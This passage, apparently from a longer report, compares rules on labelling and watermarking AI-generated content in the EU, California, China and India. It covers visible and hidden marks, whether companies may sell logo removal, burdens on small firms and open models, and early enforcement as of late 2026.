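The label must be noticeable without clicking or tapping, and in a video it should appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals. The rules are looser for obviously artistic or satirical works. A film, for example, may disclose its deepfakes in the credits, so the law gives film-makers no reason to accept a sparkle icon in every frame.

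The Code encourages providers to build in a button that adds the label when a customer generates a picture, but doesn't require one. Offering the icon costs little and helps professional customers obey the law. But the icon doesn't advertise the provider, so companies may display it less prominently than the option to export a file without a visible mark.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Legislators passed it in 2024, extended it in 2025 and revised it again in September 2026. The 2026 revision removed the threshold of one million monthly users and may have changed other terms.

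The 2025 version of California's Act requires a hidden disclosure in every AI-generated picture, video and sound recording. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must contain the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The EU's Code only encourages most of these details. California's longer list of required details would help business customers who want proof that a reseller used the model they paid for.

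The provider must also give users the option of including a visible disclosure that identifies the content as AI-generated and is very difficult to remove. The disclosure must be understandable to a reasonable person, so a brand logo that people mistake for a video editor's mark would not qualify. The provider must supply a free public detector as well.

The Act doesn't cover text. This helps explain why OpenAI could limit ChatGPT's watermark to Europe, since its home state didn't require one.

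The Act's licensing rules address marks that are lost between the model's developer and the app. A provider that licenses its system must require the customer to preserve the system's ability to add the hidden disclosure. If the provider learns that a customer has disabled this ability, it must revoke the license within 96 hours. Before the Act, a provider had a commercial reason to ignore what a paying customer did with its marks.

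The 2025 amendments go beyond European law by imposing duties on platforms and camera makers. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must check posts for standard provenance data, let users inspect it, and not knowingly strip it where preserving it is feasible. Sites that host AI models for download must not knowingly offer systems that fail to add the required disclosures. From 2028, new camera and phone models sold in California must embed origin data in each picture by default, and users must be able to turn this off.

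If these duties survive in their 2025 form, Sony might find it hard to charge Californian owners of new cameras for a basic record of origin, although it could still sell verification reports. Photographs without a record would also look more suspicious.

A violation costs up to $5,000 a day, so a provider that had no detector from 2 August to 2 December would owe up to $610,000. That is trivial for Google but far more than the €60,000 that Europe could fine the start-up with a turnover of €2 million. If the penalty is unchanged, abolishing the user threshold has exposed much smaller companies to it.

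### China and India

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require services that generate realistic content to add a visible or audible label. The services must also record in the file's metadata that AI made the content and which company provided the service. The accompanying national standard requires the visible label to combine "AI", or its Chinese equivalent, with a word for "generated" or "synthetic". On a picture, the height of the letters must be at least 5% of the length of the shortest side, or 54 pixels if that side is 1,080 pixels long.

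Article 9 of China's measures lets a provider supply content without the visible label if a user requests it and an agreement sets out the user's own labelling duties. The provider must then keep a record of who received the content for at least six months. The exception doesn't extend to the metadata. Professionals can therefore obtain pictures without the visible label, but the provider can tell the authorities who has them. That helps to trace abuse, but it also harms the privacy of people with lawful reasons for wanting such pictures.

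Anyone who posts AI content in China must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and tell viewers whether a post is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so, depending on the evidence. The measures also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools to do so. The websites that erased Sora's logo would clearly risk violating this ban if they operated in China.

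India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026 and apply to synthetic pictures, video and sound. A service that lets people create such content must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata or another technical sign of origin. The government had proposed that a visible label cover at least 10% of the picture, but dropped this from the final rules. The service may not let users remove or suppress the label or the metadata. Large social networks must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer, and label the content if it is. A company that ignores these rules risks losing its protection from liability for what its users post.

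### May a company still sell logo removal?

None of the four sets of rules mentions paid removal by name, so the answers follow from what each one requires to remain:

| Rules | May a company sell removal of a visible logo? | Must a hidden mark remain? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes, with exceptions such as minor edits |
| California, 2025 version | Yes, but it must offer users a visible AI disclosure | Yes, in pictures, video and sound |
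| China | Yes, but it may omit the required AI label only at the user's request and under Article 9's conditions | Yes, in the metadata |
| India | Only if the required AI label stays | Yes, as far as technically feasible |

China's exception doesn't mention a fee, so a provider could probably include the unlabelled version in a paid plan. In India, a company could charge to remove its own logo if a separate AI label stayed in place, but professionals who want an unmarked picture would have little reason to pay for that.

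In Europe, a customer who pays for a video without a visible logo and publishes it professionally as a realistic advertisement must label it themselves. Higgsfield can still reserve logo-free output for subscribers, but it must mark content covered by Article 50, so its statement that it "may embed" hidden markers is no longer adequate. The three generators in the Maastricht study that sold pictures without a visible mark, and apparently without a hidden one, would now have to add a hidden mark.

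These laws let companies keep using a damaged-goods strategy but require the undamaged version to keep evidence of its origin. They may also make visible marks disappear faster. Article 50 made the hidden marks Google already used the ones that counted legally, and 12 days after it took effect, Google made Gemini's visible sparkle optional. But customers had already been complaining about the sparkle, so the timing is only suggestive.

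### Objections to compulsory marking

Small companies complain, with reason, that compliance costs them proportionally more. A start-up must sign metadata, embed a watermark, run a detector and keep records of its tests, and under the guidelines an individual company's resources don't affect what counts as technically feasible. But European rules let it use marks and detectors from the model's developer or a specialist, provided they meet the standard, and the Code allows simpler procedures for small firms. About half of the organisations that had signed by the end of July were small and recent companies, which suggests that many find the burden manageable, although those that don't are unlikely to have signed. Exempting small firms would also let customers who dislike marks switch to them.

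Marking rules are harder to apply to open models. The European Commission doesn't exempt open-source AI systems from Article 50, but a model by itself is only a component, and its developer has no duty to mark anything. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into an app and offers it to others. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home for fun can leave out every mark without breaking Article 50. For systems released under open licenses, the Code asks signatories only to say in the documentation that people should not remove metadata.

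Regulators can argue that most people use finished apps, and that the law now covers the many apps that used to deliver unmarked pictures from models that mark their output. That is a considerable gain, but it does little to stop propagandists who run models on their own computers. California's duty on sites that host models might reach further, because it applies to the places where people download them. It could also discourage sites from hosting useful research models whose developers never built a marking system.

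Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a provider can comply fully while a friend who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". The Act requires that people receive clear information by their first exposure to the content. The guidelines make the problem worse because, for hidden marks, they interpret "first exposure" as the moment when someone decides to check the content and opens the detector, so a person who never checks does not count as having been exposed.

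Defenders of hidden marks argue that other people's software can turn them into visible labels. European law makes this step mostly voluntary. Platforms that only distribute other people's content are neither providers nor deployers under the AI Act, and the Commission only encourages them to preserve marks and inform viewers. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks such as disinformation, and labels are one way to do so, but this is weaker than a direct order to read a mark and display the result. Ball's objection therefore holds for much of what Europeans see. China already requires platforms to read marks and display labels, and California's 2025 amendments would require large platforms to do so from January.

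### Enforcement so far

It is too early to judge enforcement. By 5 December 2026, Article 50 had applied to new systems for four months and to older ones for three days, and no fine under either Article 50 or California's Act appears to be public. China's internet regulator acted earlier, targeting missing AI labels as part of an April 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI.

In August, Indicator and WITNESS found no dedicated public detector at seven of 13 companies, which they described as "in seeming contravention of current legal obligations". The charge is stronger under California's law, which, unlike Europe's, had no grace period for older systems. It is also weaker in Europe because a regulator there might accept C2PA's public checker as the detector for a company's metadata, though the checker can't read the company's watermark.

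The EU's AI Office supervises systems, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and national authorities handle most of the rest. Both can act on their own initiative or on a complaint, which any person or company with grounds to suspect a violation may file, including a competitor. A provider that has paid for watermarks and a detector has a commercial reason to report a rival that attracts customers by leaving them out, and it has the technical staff to prove the violation.
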